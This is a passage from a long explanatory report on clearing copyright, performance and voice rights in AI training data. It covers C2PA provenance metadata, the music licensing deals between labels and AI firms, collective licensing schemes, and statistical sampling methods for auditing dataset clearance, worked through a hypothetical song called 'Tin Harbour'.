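| 1. Composition, 60% | ISWC and publishers' share data | Training assertion, linked to the invented rights assertion | First writer or publisher |
| 2. Composition, 40% | As entry 1 | As entry 1 | Second writer or publisher |
| 3. Recording | ISRC | As entry 1 | Record label |
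| 4. Sampled 1969 recording | Its own ISRC, if it has one | Ingredient | The other label, in the ingredient's own manifest |
| 5. Composition on the 1969 recording | Its own ISWC | Rights assertion in the ingredient's manifest | The songwriter's heirs or their publisher |
| 6. Singer's performance | DDEX credits | Ingredient for the vocal take | Singer, or label after a transfer |
| 7. Guitarist's performance | Session log, if the studio kept one | Ingredient for the guitar take | Guitarist, or label after a transfer |
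| 8. Singer's voice | None | As entry 1 | Singer |

Every entry could have a place in the metadata, but several would be unsigned. The 1969 recording has no manifest, since C2PA published its first specification in December 2021. Checking software would record this ingredient's provenance as unknown, which C2PA treats as information, not a failure. "Tin Harbour" could therefore pass every check even though it contains an uncleared sample.

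The label and the writers would have to coordinate to add the other signatures. The label could collect them before it exports the song, or the writers could add theirs later in an update manifest, which records new assertions without changing the audio. An update changes only the copy it is added to, so copies already in circulation would still have only the label's permission.

### When the label agrees and a songwriter refuses

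C2PA allows several assertions of the same type in one manifest, so a manifest can contain both the label's "allowed" and the second writer's "not allowed". Validation software confirms that each assertion is intact but does not choose between them. A program that read only the first training assertion would find only the label's "allowed".

Both answers can be correct, because the label is answering for the recording and the writer for the composition. Without the invented rights assertion, the developer would see two signed, contradictory answers about the same file and could not tell which right each one covers.

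The safest rule is to treat any refusal as covering the whole file. This suits the European mining exception, where one rights holder's valid opt-out is enough to remove the file. It is too strict as a general rule because someone with no rights in the song could block its use by adding a signed refusal. It would also override the first writer's power in the United States to license the composition on their own. For a more accurate answer, a developer has to find out what each signer owns.

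Software can also remove a refusal stored in an ingredient's manifest. Suppose the owner of the soul record had issued a new copy with a manifest refusing AI training. When the producer's software imports that copy as an ingredient, it can remove most assertions from its manifest, a step C2PA calls redaction. The new manifest must list what the software removed, including the assertion's label, so an auditor could see that the copy had carried a statement about training but not what the statement said.

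### How files lose their metadata

All of this depends on the manifest still being in the file when a developer gets it. Websites often remove metadata when they process uploads. IPTC tested 15 social media sites in 2013 and again in 2016. In the second test, only the portfolio site Behance did well at both keeping and displaying metadata, according to IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos*.

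News websites have made little progress since 2018 in publishing pictures with embedded credit or copyright notices. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares its September 2026 results with a 2018 survey by the image-tracking company IMATAG. The share of pictures with a credit or copyright notice was 8% in 2018 and 7.7% in 2026, while the share with no embedded metadata rose from 80% to 89.3%. The surveys sampled pictures differently, so the rise is less certain than the lack of improvement. IPTC also cannot easily tell whether a website removed the metadata or never had it.

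Some publishers have shown that the problem can be fixed. At *USA Today*, the share of pictures with a credit rose from 0% in 2019 to 95% in one of the 2026 runs. At the *Washington Post*, it fell from 31% to 0%.

C2PA data is also harder to preserve because a hard binding matches only one version of a file. If someone converts the exported song from WAV to MP3, the new file no longer matches the hash. Software that supports C2PA can write a new manifest and list the WAV file as its parent. Other software will usually drop the manifest, and if it copies the old one, the check fails. In the November *Metawatch* run, only 0.54% of pictures, or about 40, had C2PA data.

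Dataset builders then process the files again, commonly shrinking and re-encoding pictures, cutting recordings into short clips and converting audio to a single format. Their pipelines may keep a title or caption for training and discard the other metadata. Suno, for example, paired its recordings with genre and lyrics, but an ISWC would not have helped its model generate music.

A developer could keep the original manifests in a separate table and link each one to its processed file. The developer can also sign a manifest for the dataset itself. C2PA's hard binding for collections lists a hash for every file and could cover each folder of a training dataset. An auditor could later confirm that the files had not changed since the developer signed, though this would not show that anyone had cleared the rights to them.

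### Recovering a manifest from the content

If a file has lost its manifest, software may be able to find a copy using what C2PA calls a soft binding. This can be a watermark, which is an imperceptible signal embedded in the picture or sound, or a fingerprint, which is a compact description calculated from the picture or sound. Either can survive resizing or conversion. The software looks up the watermark or fingerprint in a repository of manifests, so someone must have stored a copy there first.

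Watermarks have to be in the file before it spreads, so they could protect the new export of "Tin Harbour" but not the copies people have made since 2019. Fingerprints work on old copies too, because software can calculate them at any time.

Fingerprints can also match the wrong item. Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, in *Content ARCs* (2025), examine an international standard, the ISCC, which uses an old method to reduce a picture to a 64-bit number. If fingerprints were random, the chance that at least two of *n* pictures shared one would be approximately:

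P(n) ≈ 1 − e^(−n²/2⁶⁵)

The chance of at least one false match reaches 50% at about 5 billion pictures, but a single false match among billions would hardly matter. For a list the size of LAION-5B, the formula predicts about one false match in total. The more serious problem is that real fingerprints are not random. Balan and colleagues point out that the old method cannot distinguish small differences between pictures, so similar pictures can get the same fingerprint. Newer methods based on neural networks perform better, but they change quickly and are harder to standardise.

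In music, a fingerprint usually identifies a recording. It can lead a developer to the ISRC for "Tin Harbour" but would normally miss a cover version, even though the cover uses the same composition. It may also miss a four-second sample of an old record under new vocals. Even a correct match retrieves only what somebody entered in the repository, so if the label registered the song without listing the sample, the recovered manifest will omit it too.

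### Joining provenance, licences and payment

C2PA was not designed to record ownership or, beyond the training preference, licence terms. Balan and colleagues propose a framework called Content ARCs to fill this gap. The name stands for authenticity, rights and compensation, and each is a stage:

- **Authenticity.** A C2PA manifest, a watermark or fingerprint, and a registry identify the file and its history.
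- **Rights.** The rights holder states licence terms in a machine-readable language such as ODRL, and a registry records who has issued or revoked a licence.
- **Compensation.** Software pays the rights holder when a developer uses the licence.

For "Tin Harbour", a developer would fingerprint the file, find its registry entry, accept the terms for AI training and trigger a payment. Nobody would need to negotiate, which is the framework's main attraction. Developers often argue that asking permission for billions of files is impractical, and automatic licensing would weaken that argument.

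The payment stage is the least developed. A developer that shared $1 billion equally among the pictures in LAION-5B would pay about 17 cents for each, and several rights holders might have to split it. The developer could instead pay only for the training items that most influenced a particular output. EKILA, an existing system, pays the owners of the training images that look most similar to the generated one, but an image could resemble the output without having had much influence on it. Methods that try to measure influence do not yet work for billions of items.

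Balan and colleagues compare seven existing systems with their framework and find that none provides all of it. EKILA comes closest, but it leaves licence terms as free text that software cannot interpret. They identify several other gaps:

- No standard for machine-readable rights and payment has support comparable to C2PA's.
- Nobody has settled who would run the registries or bear liability for errors in them.
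- Few artists use digital identity systems, so most of these projects identify people by a cryptocurrency wallet.
- Developers have no good way to search for content that is available to license.
- Compliance depends on the courts, since the framework does not lock files, and copyright law on training is still changing.
- There have been few real-world trials of whether the business model works.

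Another gap is that one file can have several rights holders. The framework describes a rights holder who asserts ownership of a file and licenses it, and EKILA represents that ownership with a single digital token. If the label registered "Tin Harbour" first, the system could automatically pay the label for every use while the songwriters received nothing. The system could use ingredients to send part of the money to the owners of the 1969 record, but only if the label had listed the sample. It would help to register the composition, the recording, the performances and the voice separately, and to release payment only after every necessary holder had agreed. The system would then need to know who those holders were, and automatic payment would have to wait until the last of them agreed.

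## Do licensing deals and schemes clear every right?

Several developers have signed contracts with record labels and music publishers, which control many rights at once, without waiting for a system that could pay every rights holder automatically. Collecting societies, websites and a certification body offer other ways to license or check training data.

The law firm Venable (2026) separates training permissions, which cover the content a developer may use to build a model, from output permissions, which cover what the model produces. A singer might let a model learn from her recordings but refuse to let users generate new songs in her voice. Much of the argument over the recent music deals is about which permission the artists were asked for.

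### Warner and Suno

Suno released the v6 series, its first models under its settlement with Warner, on 9 September 2026. It retired its older models. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, described the training data as licensed music and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno said "user data" meant records of which of two generated songs a user preferred, not the audio that users upload. However, its terms of service give it a perpetual licence to train on whatever users submit, though a fan who uploads "Tin Harbour" has no rights in the song to grant.

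Warner chose which music to give Suno. Suno shares part of its revenue with its licensing partners, which decide how to distribute the money. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno is also adding music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe and its distribution service TuneCore.

Warner's promises to its artists mainly concern outputs. Warner Music Group announced that artists and songwriters would have full control over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. According to Complete Music Update's *Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal*, this requires consent before a voice or likeness appears in an output and before users remix a song, but not before training. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that when the deal produced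 its first models, neither Warner nor Suno disclosed how many songs Warner had supplied or whether artists could refuse.

Artists know even less about their pay. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026) describes a staff note in which Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote that artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. The note gave no rate, and Brody declined to disclose the financial terms. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026) reports that Suno also plans products built around individual artists who opt in, but had no payment structure for them at launch.

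The deal may also leave compositions uncleared. Warner owns a large music publisher as well as its labels, but many songs on its recordings come from writers signed to other publishers. If Warner released "Tin Harbour" and Universal published both of its writers, Warner could license the recording but not the composition. Leaving out data "from Universal or Sony" excludes files those companies supplied, but not necessarily songs they own. Suno has not named the catalogues it used, so outsiders cannot check whether Warner held back recordings of other publishers' songs.

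A new licence does not settle claims over the older models either. GEMA, the Danish and Canadian collecting societies Koda and SOCAN, and the music publisher Round Hill have all sued Suno. Suno's customers also get little protection against claims. In its terms, Suno does not warrant that copyright will exist in a generated song, and it warns that rights holders may be able to collect revenue when users distribute one elsewhere. Whether Warner has promised to cover Suno against other people's claims is confidential.

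### Universal with Udio, and Klay with all three major labels

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) describes a planned subscription service on which fans customise, stream and share music, using AI trained on licensed music from Universal's artists. Universal said that its artists would receive money from both the settlement and the new licences, but the amounts are not public.

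Udio keeps generated songs in a "walled garden", so users cannot download them or release them elsewhere. Universal Music Group announced that fingerprinting and filtering would also apply before the new service opened. Suno lets paying users download songs, which a Universal executive indicated was a key reason Universal and Suno had not settled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*. A walled garden doesn't clear any rights, but it limits the damage if one is missing, because Udio can delete a song that copies an unlicensed tune. Suno cannot recall a copy that a user has already downloaded.

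Udio has since signed deals with Warner, with the publisher Kobalt and with Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels. Sony is still suing Udio over 30,000 songs. Udio could therefore need Sony's permission to use a Universal recording of a song by a Sony songwriter.

Klay, a Los Angeles company building a similar service, has come closest to solving this problem. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026), it has separate agreements with all three major labels and their publishing arms, and trains only on licensed music. If a Universal recording contains a Sony composition, Klay can have a licence for both. The article, written by two lawyers, still lists the scope of consent as an open question, including whether artists can limit AI use to particular projects.

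Independent publishers gained access to these deals in June 2026, when the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), an American trade body, agreed template licences with Udio and Klay. Joining is optional, according to Complete Music Update's *NMPA unveils AI licensing deals with Udio and Klay* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers strike AI licensing deals with Udio and KLAY* reports that the templates value compositions and recordings equally for training, which the association's head, David Israelite, said it had "always demanded". The fixed split removes one negotiation from each song, but the publisher must still control the share it licenses.

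### Did the artists give the labels these rights?

On 22 June 2026 a coalition of artists', songwriters' and managers' groups objected to how labels and publishers were obtaining AI rights. In a letter published as EMMA's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, they complained that the major companies write to artists saying they are opted in by default, and make AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. The coalition wants specific consent, a stated duration and a way to withdraw. According to Music Week, it also complained that companies often seek consent only for using a voice, not for training on the music.

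According to AXS TV, the lawyer Jason Boyarski told *Billboard* that some labels had taken the position that "they technically don't need special approvals to train". They would be relying on general clauses that let a label license and exploit a recording. Whether such a clause covers training depends on its wording and on the law that governs the contract, so a label may have the right for one artist but not another.

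Newer contracts can be much clearer. The Executive Brief's *Artists and songwriters warn AI deals* quotes a clause from B1 Recordings, a Sony-owned dance label, that grants unlimited, exclusive rights to use the recording in generative AI systems. The clause describes AI training as analysis to extract information on "patterns, trends and correlations", nearly the same words as the EU's definition of data mining. A performer who signed this would struggle to argue that the deal didn't cover training.

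The coalition's claim is stronger for some rights than for others. Its list of rights that labels cannot treat as their own assets includes neighbouring rights, such as the European performer's right, but performers often transfer that right to their labels. Moral rights, such as an author's right to object to distortion of a work, are harder to sign away, and in France an author cannot transfer them. A singer's voice also remains the singer's unless the contract covers it. The American musicians' union is separately testing in court whether labels owe session players money for AI licences.

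### How far can a performer sign away a voice?

A label could try to clear the last entry for "Tin Harbour" by having the singer sign a release for any use of her voice, in any medium, forever. Television producers already use similar forms. Contestants on *America's Got Talent*, for example, grant perpetual rights in their likeness, including for media not yet invented.

Mundy-Jackson argues in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* (2026) that courts should refuse to enforce such contracts for AI-made performances unless legislators provide for them. The argument starts from an old limit on contracts for personal services. An American court may award damages against a singer who refuses to perform, but it will not order her to sing. A company with a digital replica could produce the performance anyway, which would defeat the purpose of the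 limit.

Mundy-Jackson also worries about resale. A performer may trust the company that first acquires the rights but not a later buyer, and the audience may believe that she gave every performance herself. Many people who sign broad releases also have little bargaining power. For these reasons, Mundy-Jackson would apply the same scepticism to contracts already signed and to some contracts between equals.

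The case is strong for a contestant who signed a form before voice cloning was practical. It is weaker for a retired star who has a lawyer, understands the technology and wants to sell a replica. Refusing to enforce her contract would protect her from later uses but also lower what buyers would pay her. A rule based on informed consent would protect the contestant and still let the star sell.

California has a rule of that kind. Under section 927 of its Labor Code, a contract term can be unenforceable if it allows a digital replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. This applies only if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated those rights nor a suitable union agreement. The section covers new performances fixed since the start of 2025, even under an older contract.

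Both the statute and Mundy-Jackson's argument concern new performances. If a developer trains on the recording of "Tin Harbour" and never produces the singer's voice, neither gives her a clear objection. A label's release could therefore cover training but not a user's request for a new song in her voice.

### Collective licences for songs, books and pictures

A collecting society can license thousands of creators' works in one contract. STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, launched an AI training licence in September 2025. Its first licensee was Songfox, a start-up far smaller than Suno. Developers pay a mix of fees and shares of revenue, and must use software that traces generated music back to the songs behind it.

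GEMA published its own licence terms in September 2024, asking generative AI companies for 30% of their net income plus a share of what the generated music earns later, for example from streaming. Developers could accept this offer, but Suno had no such licence when the Munich court ruled against it in July 2026.

Either licence would cover compositions only. A developer could train on sheet music with just one of them, or on new recordings of the songs if the musicians also agreed. A developer that wanted the existing recording of "Tin Harbour" would also need the label's permission. A society also cannot license a share that its members do not control, so a missing signature, as with the Alphaville songs, would leave a gap in a German licence.

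The British scheme covers published text and images. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which already licenses photocopying and scanning, announced it in April 2025 with the societies for authors and publishers, and planned to launch it later that year. Because the agency also works with societies for visual artists, the scheme could pay a book's illustrator as well as its author. Music publishers are not part of it, so a song lyric quoted in the book would still need separate permission.

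### Permission attached to a video or a web address

In December 2024, YouTube added a setting that lets creators allow other companies to train AI models on their videos. It is off by default, and a creator can choose particular companies from a list or allow all of them. YouTube's rules require any applicable rights holders, as well as the uploader, to allow the use. These can include the owners of material detected by Content ID, YouTube's system for recognising copyrighted works.

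YouTube's training setting is one of the few schemes that checks for more than one right in the same item. If a fan uses "Tin Harbour" in a holiday video and allows training, the label can still keep the video out. But the check covers only rights holders YouTube can identify. A major label will normally have registered its recording, while the second songwriter may have no publisher in the system. Content ID does not check for the rights of a guitarist or of a stranger on the beach. The setting also doesn't provide a file or a payment, and YouTube's terms still restrict downloading.

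It does not control Google's own training. In seeking to dismiss a lawsuit by artists over its music model Lyria 3, Google has argued that it may train on any music uploaded to YouTube, according to Interspace Music's *NMPA Inks AI Licensing Deals with Udio and Klay*. A songwriter whose work a fan uploaded never accepted YouTube's terms, so an argument based on those terms would be weakest against that songwriter.

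Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which publishers and web companies launched in September 2025, attaches machine-readable terms to web addresses. A site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, points to a licence file. That file lists the permitted uses, such as search or AI training, and whether they are free, require attribution, or require payment for each page collected or each answer that uses the page. A related organisation, the RSL Collective, negotiates for publishers as a group.

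The licence file can include warranties, for example that the publisher owns the content or has authority to license it. A Creative Commons label offers less, but a small website may be unable to pay if its warranty is false. Licensing by web address is also too coarse for some rights. The magazine from the earlier example could set different terms for its article and its agency photograph, because they have different addresses, but not for the chorus of "Tin Harbour", which is part of the article's text.

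### What Fairly Trained inspects

Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024 by the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models but does not license anything. It accepts training data that is covered by a contract with someone who has the necessary rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. A company that relies on fair use for copyrighted works does not qualify.

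A developer seeking Fairly Trained certification submits a written account of its sources, its licences and how it checks its data suppliers. It must also keep records of what it used in training. Fairly Trained therefore examines whether the company's process is sound, but does not trace each song's chain of title. A careful developer could pass with "Tin Harbour" in its dataset if it had reasonably accepted the label's assurance about the guitarist. The criteria also focus on copyright, so a certificate gives little assurance that rights in the singer's voice were cleared.

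The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Who grants | Rights and use | Protection if someone else claims | What it can leave uncleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner–Suno | Warner | Music that Warner chose, for training; voices and remixes with artists' consent | Confidential | Other publishers' compositions; performances and samples that Warner does not control |
| Universal–Udio | Universal | Universal's music, for training and use inside the platform | Confidential | Rights held by Sony or by companies without a deal |
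| Klay's deals | The three major labels and their publishers | Recordings and compositions, for training and an interactive service | Confidential | Independent owners who have not joined; artists' rights outside the labels' contracts |
| NMPA templates | Publishers that join | Compositions, for Udio and Klay | Not public | Recordings; shares held by other publishers |
| STIM and GEMA | The society | Members' compositions, for generative AI | Depends on the contract | Recordings, performances, voices, non-members' shares |
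| British licence | Copyright Licensing Agency | Published text and images, for training | Depends on the contract | Lyrics, likenesses, creators who stay out |
| YouTube setting | Uploader and identified rights holders | Videos, for training by chosen companies | No indemnity from the setting itself | Rights that nobody has claimed on YouTube |
| RSL | Website publisher | Content at a web address, for stated uses | Optional warranties from the publisher | Other people's work inside a page |
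| Fairly Trained | Nobody; it certifies the developer | Checks the basis for training | None | Errors in suppliers' title; likeness |

### Do many separate consents block useful datasets?

Critics of mandatory licensing argue that if every rights holder in every file of training data has a veto, developers will end up with datasets that are too small or too expensive. The law professor Michael Heller described a similar problem, the "tragedy of the anticommons", in 1998, after noticing that shops in Moscow stood empty while traders worked from kiosks on the pavements outside. Several bodies held rights over each shop, and any one of them could stop the others from using it.

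If each song needs eight consents and each holder independently agrees 90% of the time, a developer can expect to clear only about 43% of songs (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). With four consents, it can expect to clear about 66%.

Separate owners can also make the total price too high, even if all of them are willing to sell. Suppose licensing costs the owners nothing, and the number of buyers falls in a straight line as the price rises until, at some maximum price, nobody buys. A single owner of every right in a dataset would earn most by charging half the maximum. If *n* owners each set a price for their own part, the total settles at *n*/(*n* + 1) of the maximum. Four owners would charge 80% of it in total, and only a fifth of potential buyers would pay, compared with half under a single owner. The four together would also earn less than the single owner.

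Defenders of licensing reply that intermediaries reduce the number of negotiations. A publisher can negotiate for thousands of writers, a collective licence sets one price, and a warranty moves the risk of a mistake to the company best placed to avoid it. The NMPA templates support this reply because they fix the relative value of songs and recordings in advance instead of leaving each owner to hold out for more.

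Training data also differs from a shop in Moscow because a developer rarely needs one particular song. If the sample in "Tin Harbour" is too hard to clear, the developer can leave the song out and license another. Suno called v6 its best model yet, though it was trained without data from Universal or Sony. The models trained on the Common Pile's openly licensed text also performed well.

The evidence from Suno is weaker than it appears because, according to Axios, the company built v6 using technical and preference lessons from earlier models trained on unlicensed recordings. A new company could not start with those lessons. Leaving out songs that are hard to clear also changes what a model learns. Sample-based hip-hop and songs with many co-writers would be left out more often than solo piano pieces, so the anticommons problem can distort a dataset even when it doesn't prevent anyone from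 building one.

The music deals avoid many separate consents mainly by not seeking them. Warner could supply a catalogue quickly because it chose the music itself, which is the kind of decision the artists' coalition objects to. If the recording contracts cover training, Warner has shown that an intermediary can solve the problem. Otherwise, the claims remain unpaid and the developer just doesn't see them.

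Warranties have a similar limit. They can cover a developer's losses from a lawsuit, but they do not bind the person who sued. Getty's promise to indemnify Stability, for example, gave Stability no right to use the pictures. A court could still order a developer with a strong warranty to stop offering its model.

Whether bargaining works depends partly on the dataset. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, calls a model "bounded" if its data sources and their provenance are easy to identify, as with a model trained on one television programme's scripts. If the rights are also clearly defined, Lutes expects the parties to negotiate efficiently without much intervention. Klay's catalogue deals come close to meeting both conditions, though "Tin Harbour" shows that a developer can know exactly where a file came from and still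 not know who owns every right in it. A web crawl meets neither condition, and neither RSL nor a collective licence covers owners who have not joined.

Under extended collective licensing, the law lets a representative society also license the works of non-members, who can usually opt out. The Nordic countries have long used this system for other purposes. Australia's government was reportedly considering it for AI in autumn 2026, alongside a safe harbour for developers that pay into a fund or sign a set number of deals. News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders' groups replied that such schemes would let developers take content without permission and would destroy a growing market for voluntary licences. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) said the proposals address a problem that does not exist.

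These groups represent owners who can expect to earn from voluntary deals, and the size of that market is a poor guide to the prospects of a photographer or forum user whom no developer will approach. A default licence might bring such people a small payment they would not otherwise get, but they would lose the power to refuse unless they learned of the scheme in time. Even with a default licence, a songwriters' society could clear only the compositions in "Tin Harbour". The recording and the performances would need separate schemes, and the singer would still have to decide whether to allow the use of her voice.

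## How would an audit check each right, and what could it show?

A developer that has signed several licences still needs to know which rights in each file they cover. An auditor could find out in six steps, which work for songs, photographs and web pages:

1. Write down the use and the countries in question, such as training a music generator in the United States and offering it in Germany.
2. Draw a random sample of items from the dataset.
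3. List every right that each sampled item carries.
4. Look for other people's works inside the item, and make the same list for each of them.
5. Grade the evidence that the holder of each right has agreed to the use.
6. Count the item as cleared only if the evidence is good enough for every right on its lists.

Published audits of dataset licences record one set of terms for a whole dataset or source, so they stop before step 3.

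The auditor needs the files and a record of where each one came from, and outsiders often have neither. In Modrzejewski and colleagues' tables comparing music generators, 43 of the 105 entries had training data that was undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. Even a public corpus can lack the records. Kandpal and colleagues could not tell exactly which licences were accepted for Common Corpus, another large collection of open text, because its compilers had not kept full licence information for each document.

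### Listing the rights

The list depends on the type of item.

| Item | Rights in the item itself | Works that are often embedded in it |
|---|---|---|
| Song | Each share of the composition, the recording, each performance, each recognisable voice | Samples, borrowed melodies, quoted lyrics |
| Photograph | The photographer's copyright, the likeness of each person shown | Murals, posters, logos, other photographs |
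| Web page | The article, each reader's comments, personal data | Lyrics, long quotations, pictures, videos |

An item passes the check for any right that does not apply to it. An instrumental, for example, has no singer, so there are no voice rights to clear.

Embedded works are easy to overlook. For "Tin Harbour", the auditor has to spot the four-second sample before listing the rights in it. Credits help if the producer listed the sample.

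Researchers at Sony AI looked for embedded material in photographs when they built FHIBE, an image dataset for testing whether computer-vision systems treat different groups of people equally well. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe running two logo detectors over the pictures, reviewing the matches by hand and excluding pictures with logos. They acknowledge that no reviewer can recognise every logo. They also used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, which changed about 10% of the pictures. Removing someone from a picture avoids the need for their consent, but it is much harder to remove a sample that a producer has mixed into a chorus.

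### Grading the evidence

The auditor then grades the evidence for each right. The table illustrates four grades with a version of "Tin Harbour" in which the record label and a songwriters' society have both licensed training.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Contract seen | The auditor has read the licence and the contracts that connect the licensor to the right's first owner | The label's licence for the recording, with its contracts with the singer and the producer |
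| B. Registry entry | The licensor's database lists the right, but the auditor has not seen the contract behind the entry | The society's entry for the first writer's 60% share |
| C. Uploader's statement | Whoever supplied the item says they hold or have cleared the right | The label's assurance that it controls the guitarist's performance |
| D. Nothing | Nobody has shown or stated any permission | The second writer's share, the 1969 sample |

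A song's overall grade is the lowest grade among its rights, because one missing permission is enough for a lawsuit. "Tin Harbour" gets a D, even though the label's paperwork is excellent. An audit could report two totals, one counting only songs graded A and one counting songs graded A or B. The difference is the part of the dataset that depends on database entries nobody has checked against a contract.

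The grade can also differ by country, as it does for a composition that only one of two co-writers has licensed.

The Sony researchers found that even grade A evidence can be false. They required a signed copyright agreement for every picture and consent forms from the people shown. They rejected 5,855 pictures, about 27% of those that had passed their first quality checks, because of problems with these forms. They then removed 3,848 more because they suspected that the person who submitted the picture was not the person in it.

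The second group had passed the check on forms, so the researchers needed other evidence. They searched online for copies of the pictures and looked for landmarks that contradicted the stated location. Xiang and colleagues suspect that their payment rules encouraged the fraud, because the companies collecting the pictures paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people.

An auditor of music contracts could make a similar outside check by writing to some of the guitarists and songwriters whose signatures are in the files. Financial auditors do much the same when they ask a client's bank to confirm a balance.

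### From four clearance rates to one

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 songs, the developer has cleared the recording for 98% of songs, the composition for 90%, the performances for 85% and the singer's likeness for 60%. How many songs have all four rights cleared?

The number of fully cleared songs depends on whether the gaps fall in the same songs. The recording is uncleared in 200 songs, the composition in 1,000, the performances in 1,500 and the singer's likeness in 4,000, for a total of 6,700 gaps. If every gap is in a different song, only 3,300 of the 10,000 songs are fully cleared. If all the other gaps are in songs where the likeness is also uncleared, 6,000 songs are fully cleared.

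In general, if a developer has cleared right *i* for a share *p*ᵢ of the items, the share *C* with all *n* rights cleared must satisfy:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *C* ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ

For the 10,000 songs, the lower limit is 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60 − 3 = 0.33, and the upper limit is 0.60. If the rights are independent, meaning that clearing one makes clearing another neither more nor less likely, *C* is the product of the shares:

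0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 0.45

That gives about 4,500 songs, but in practice the rights are unlikely to be independent. Someone who wrote, played, sang and recorded their own song can clear all four rights with one signature. In a dataset with many such songs, the gaps would be concentrated in the remaining songs, which would move the total towards 6,000. In a major label's catalogue, the stars with the best-documented contracts may be the least willing to license their voices. The gaps would then be spread over more songs, which would move the total towards 3,300.

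Embedded works widen the range. If a fifth of the songs also contain an uncleared sample, the sum rises by 0.80 and the lower limit falls to 1,300 songs, while the upper limit stays at 6,000. With eight rights, each cleared for 90% of songs, between 20% and 90% of songs could be fully cleared.

An auditor therefore has to check every right on the same sampled songs. If one firm checks the recordings in one sample and another firm checks the compositions in a different sample, their combined results give only a range. An auditor who checks all four rights in the same 300 songs can count the songs that pass all four. If 135 pass, the estimate is 45%, with a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. That puts the total between roughly 3,900 and 5,100 songs, a much narrower range than 3,300 to 6,000.

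### How many songs to check

Now suppose the auditor draws 300 songs at random from a better dataset and finds them all fully cleared. If 1% of the songs had a defect, meaning at least one uncleared right, the chance of drawing 300 without a defect would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 1%.

If a sample of *n* items has no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate is approximately 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. One defect among the 300 songs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

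A limit of 1% allows 100 uncleared songs in a dataset of 10,000. At the $150,000 per work that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell are seeking from Anthropic, those songs could cost $15 million. A larger dataset doesn't need a larger sample to establish the same limit, but the limit then allows more defects. In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, 1% would be more than 58 million pictures.

Sampling makes a careful audit practical. Checking eight rights in each of 300 songs takes 2,400 checks. If each took an hour, one person could finish in a little over a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 songs and ten times the work.

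The limit applies to the dataset as a whole and can hide a bad part of it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, the rule of three also works for subgroups of patients, such as an age group, and an auditor can apply it to genres in the same way. If 50 of the 300 songs are hip-hop, the limit for hip-hop is about 6%. An auditor would expect trouble in sample-based music, so they could draw extra songs from that group. The songs should also come from across the dataset. Songs on one album often share contracts, so checking ten songs from each of 30 albums may reveal little more than checking 30 songs.

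The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every defect in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no side effects does not prove a treatment safe, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an auditor detects only a share *s* of the defects, the limit becomes approximately:

3 / (*n* × *s*)

If an auditor who catches half of all defects finds none in 300 songs, the audit can rule out only defect rates above 2%. If the auditor catches only a tenth of defects, that limit rises to 10%.

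The FHIBE researchers checked a sample of their collection to find out what their earlier checks had missed. After removing the suspicious pictures, the researchers had 2,017 people left. They chose 400 of these people at random and had a specialist work out where each picture was taken and search the web for copies, which would have taken too long for the whole collection. The specialist found pictures of 14 people online, or 3.5% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Some of these people may have posted their own pictures, so the figure does not measure fraud directly.

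### Screening every file for known music

Software can compare every file in a dataset with a database of known recordings, which helps an auditor find embedded music outside the sample. Stability AI did this in 2024 for Stable Audio Open.

Evans and colleagues used a sound-labeling program to pick out the Freesound recordings worth checking. They set its threshold so that it flagged every test track from the Free Music Archive. Those tracks are music from start to finish, whereas most of the recordings the team removed were field recordings with a song in the background. A program that flags every complete track could easily miss a song playing faintly behind traffic, so the test gives little evidence of how well it finds the recordings most likely to cause problems.

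The method has changed little since then. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Audio 3*, describe newer models trained on licensed audio and Creative Commons recordings. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the team screened its Freesound recordings in the same way, again through an unnamed detection company. *Stable Audio 3* claims that artists and developers can use the models "without legal concerns". The screening cannot support that claim because, as Modrzejewski and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the data are free of copyrighted material or show that anyone cleared every right.

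### What fingerprints miss

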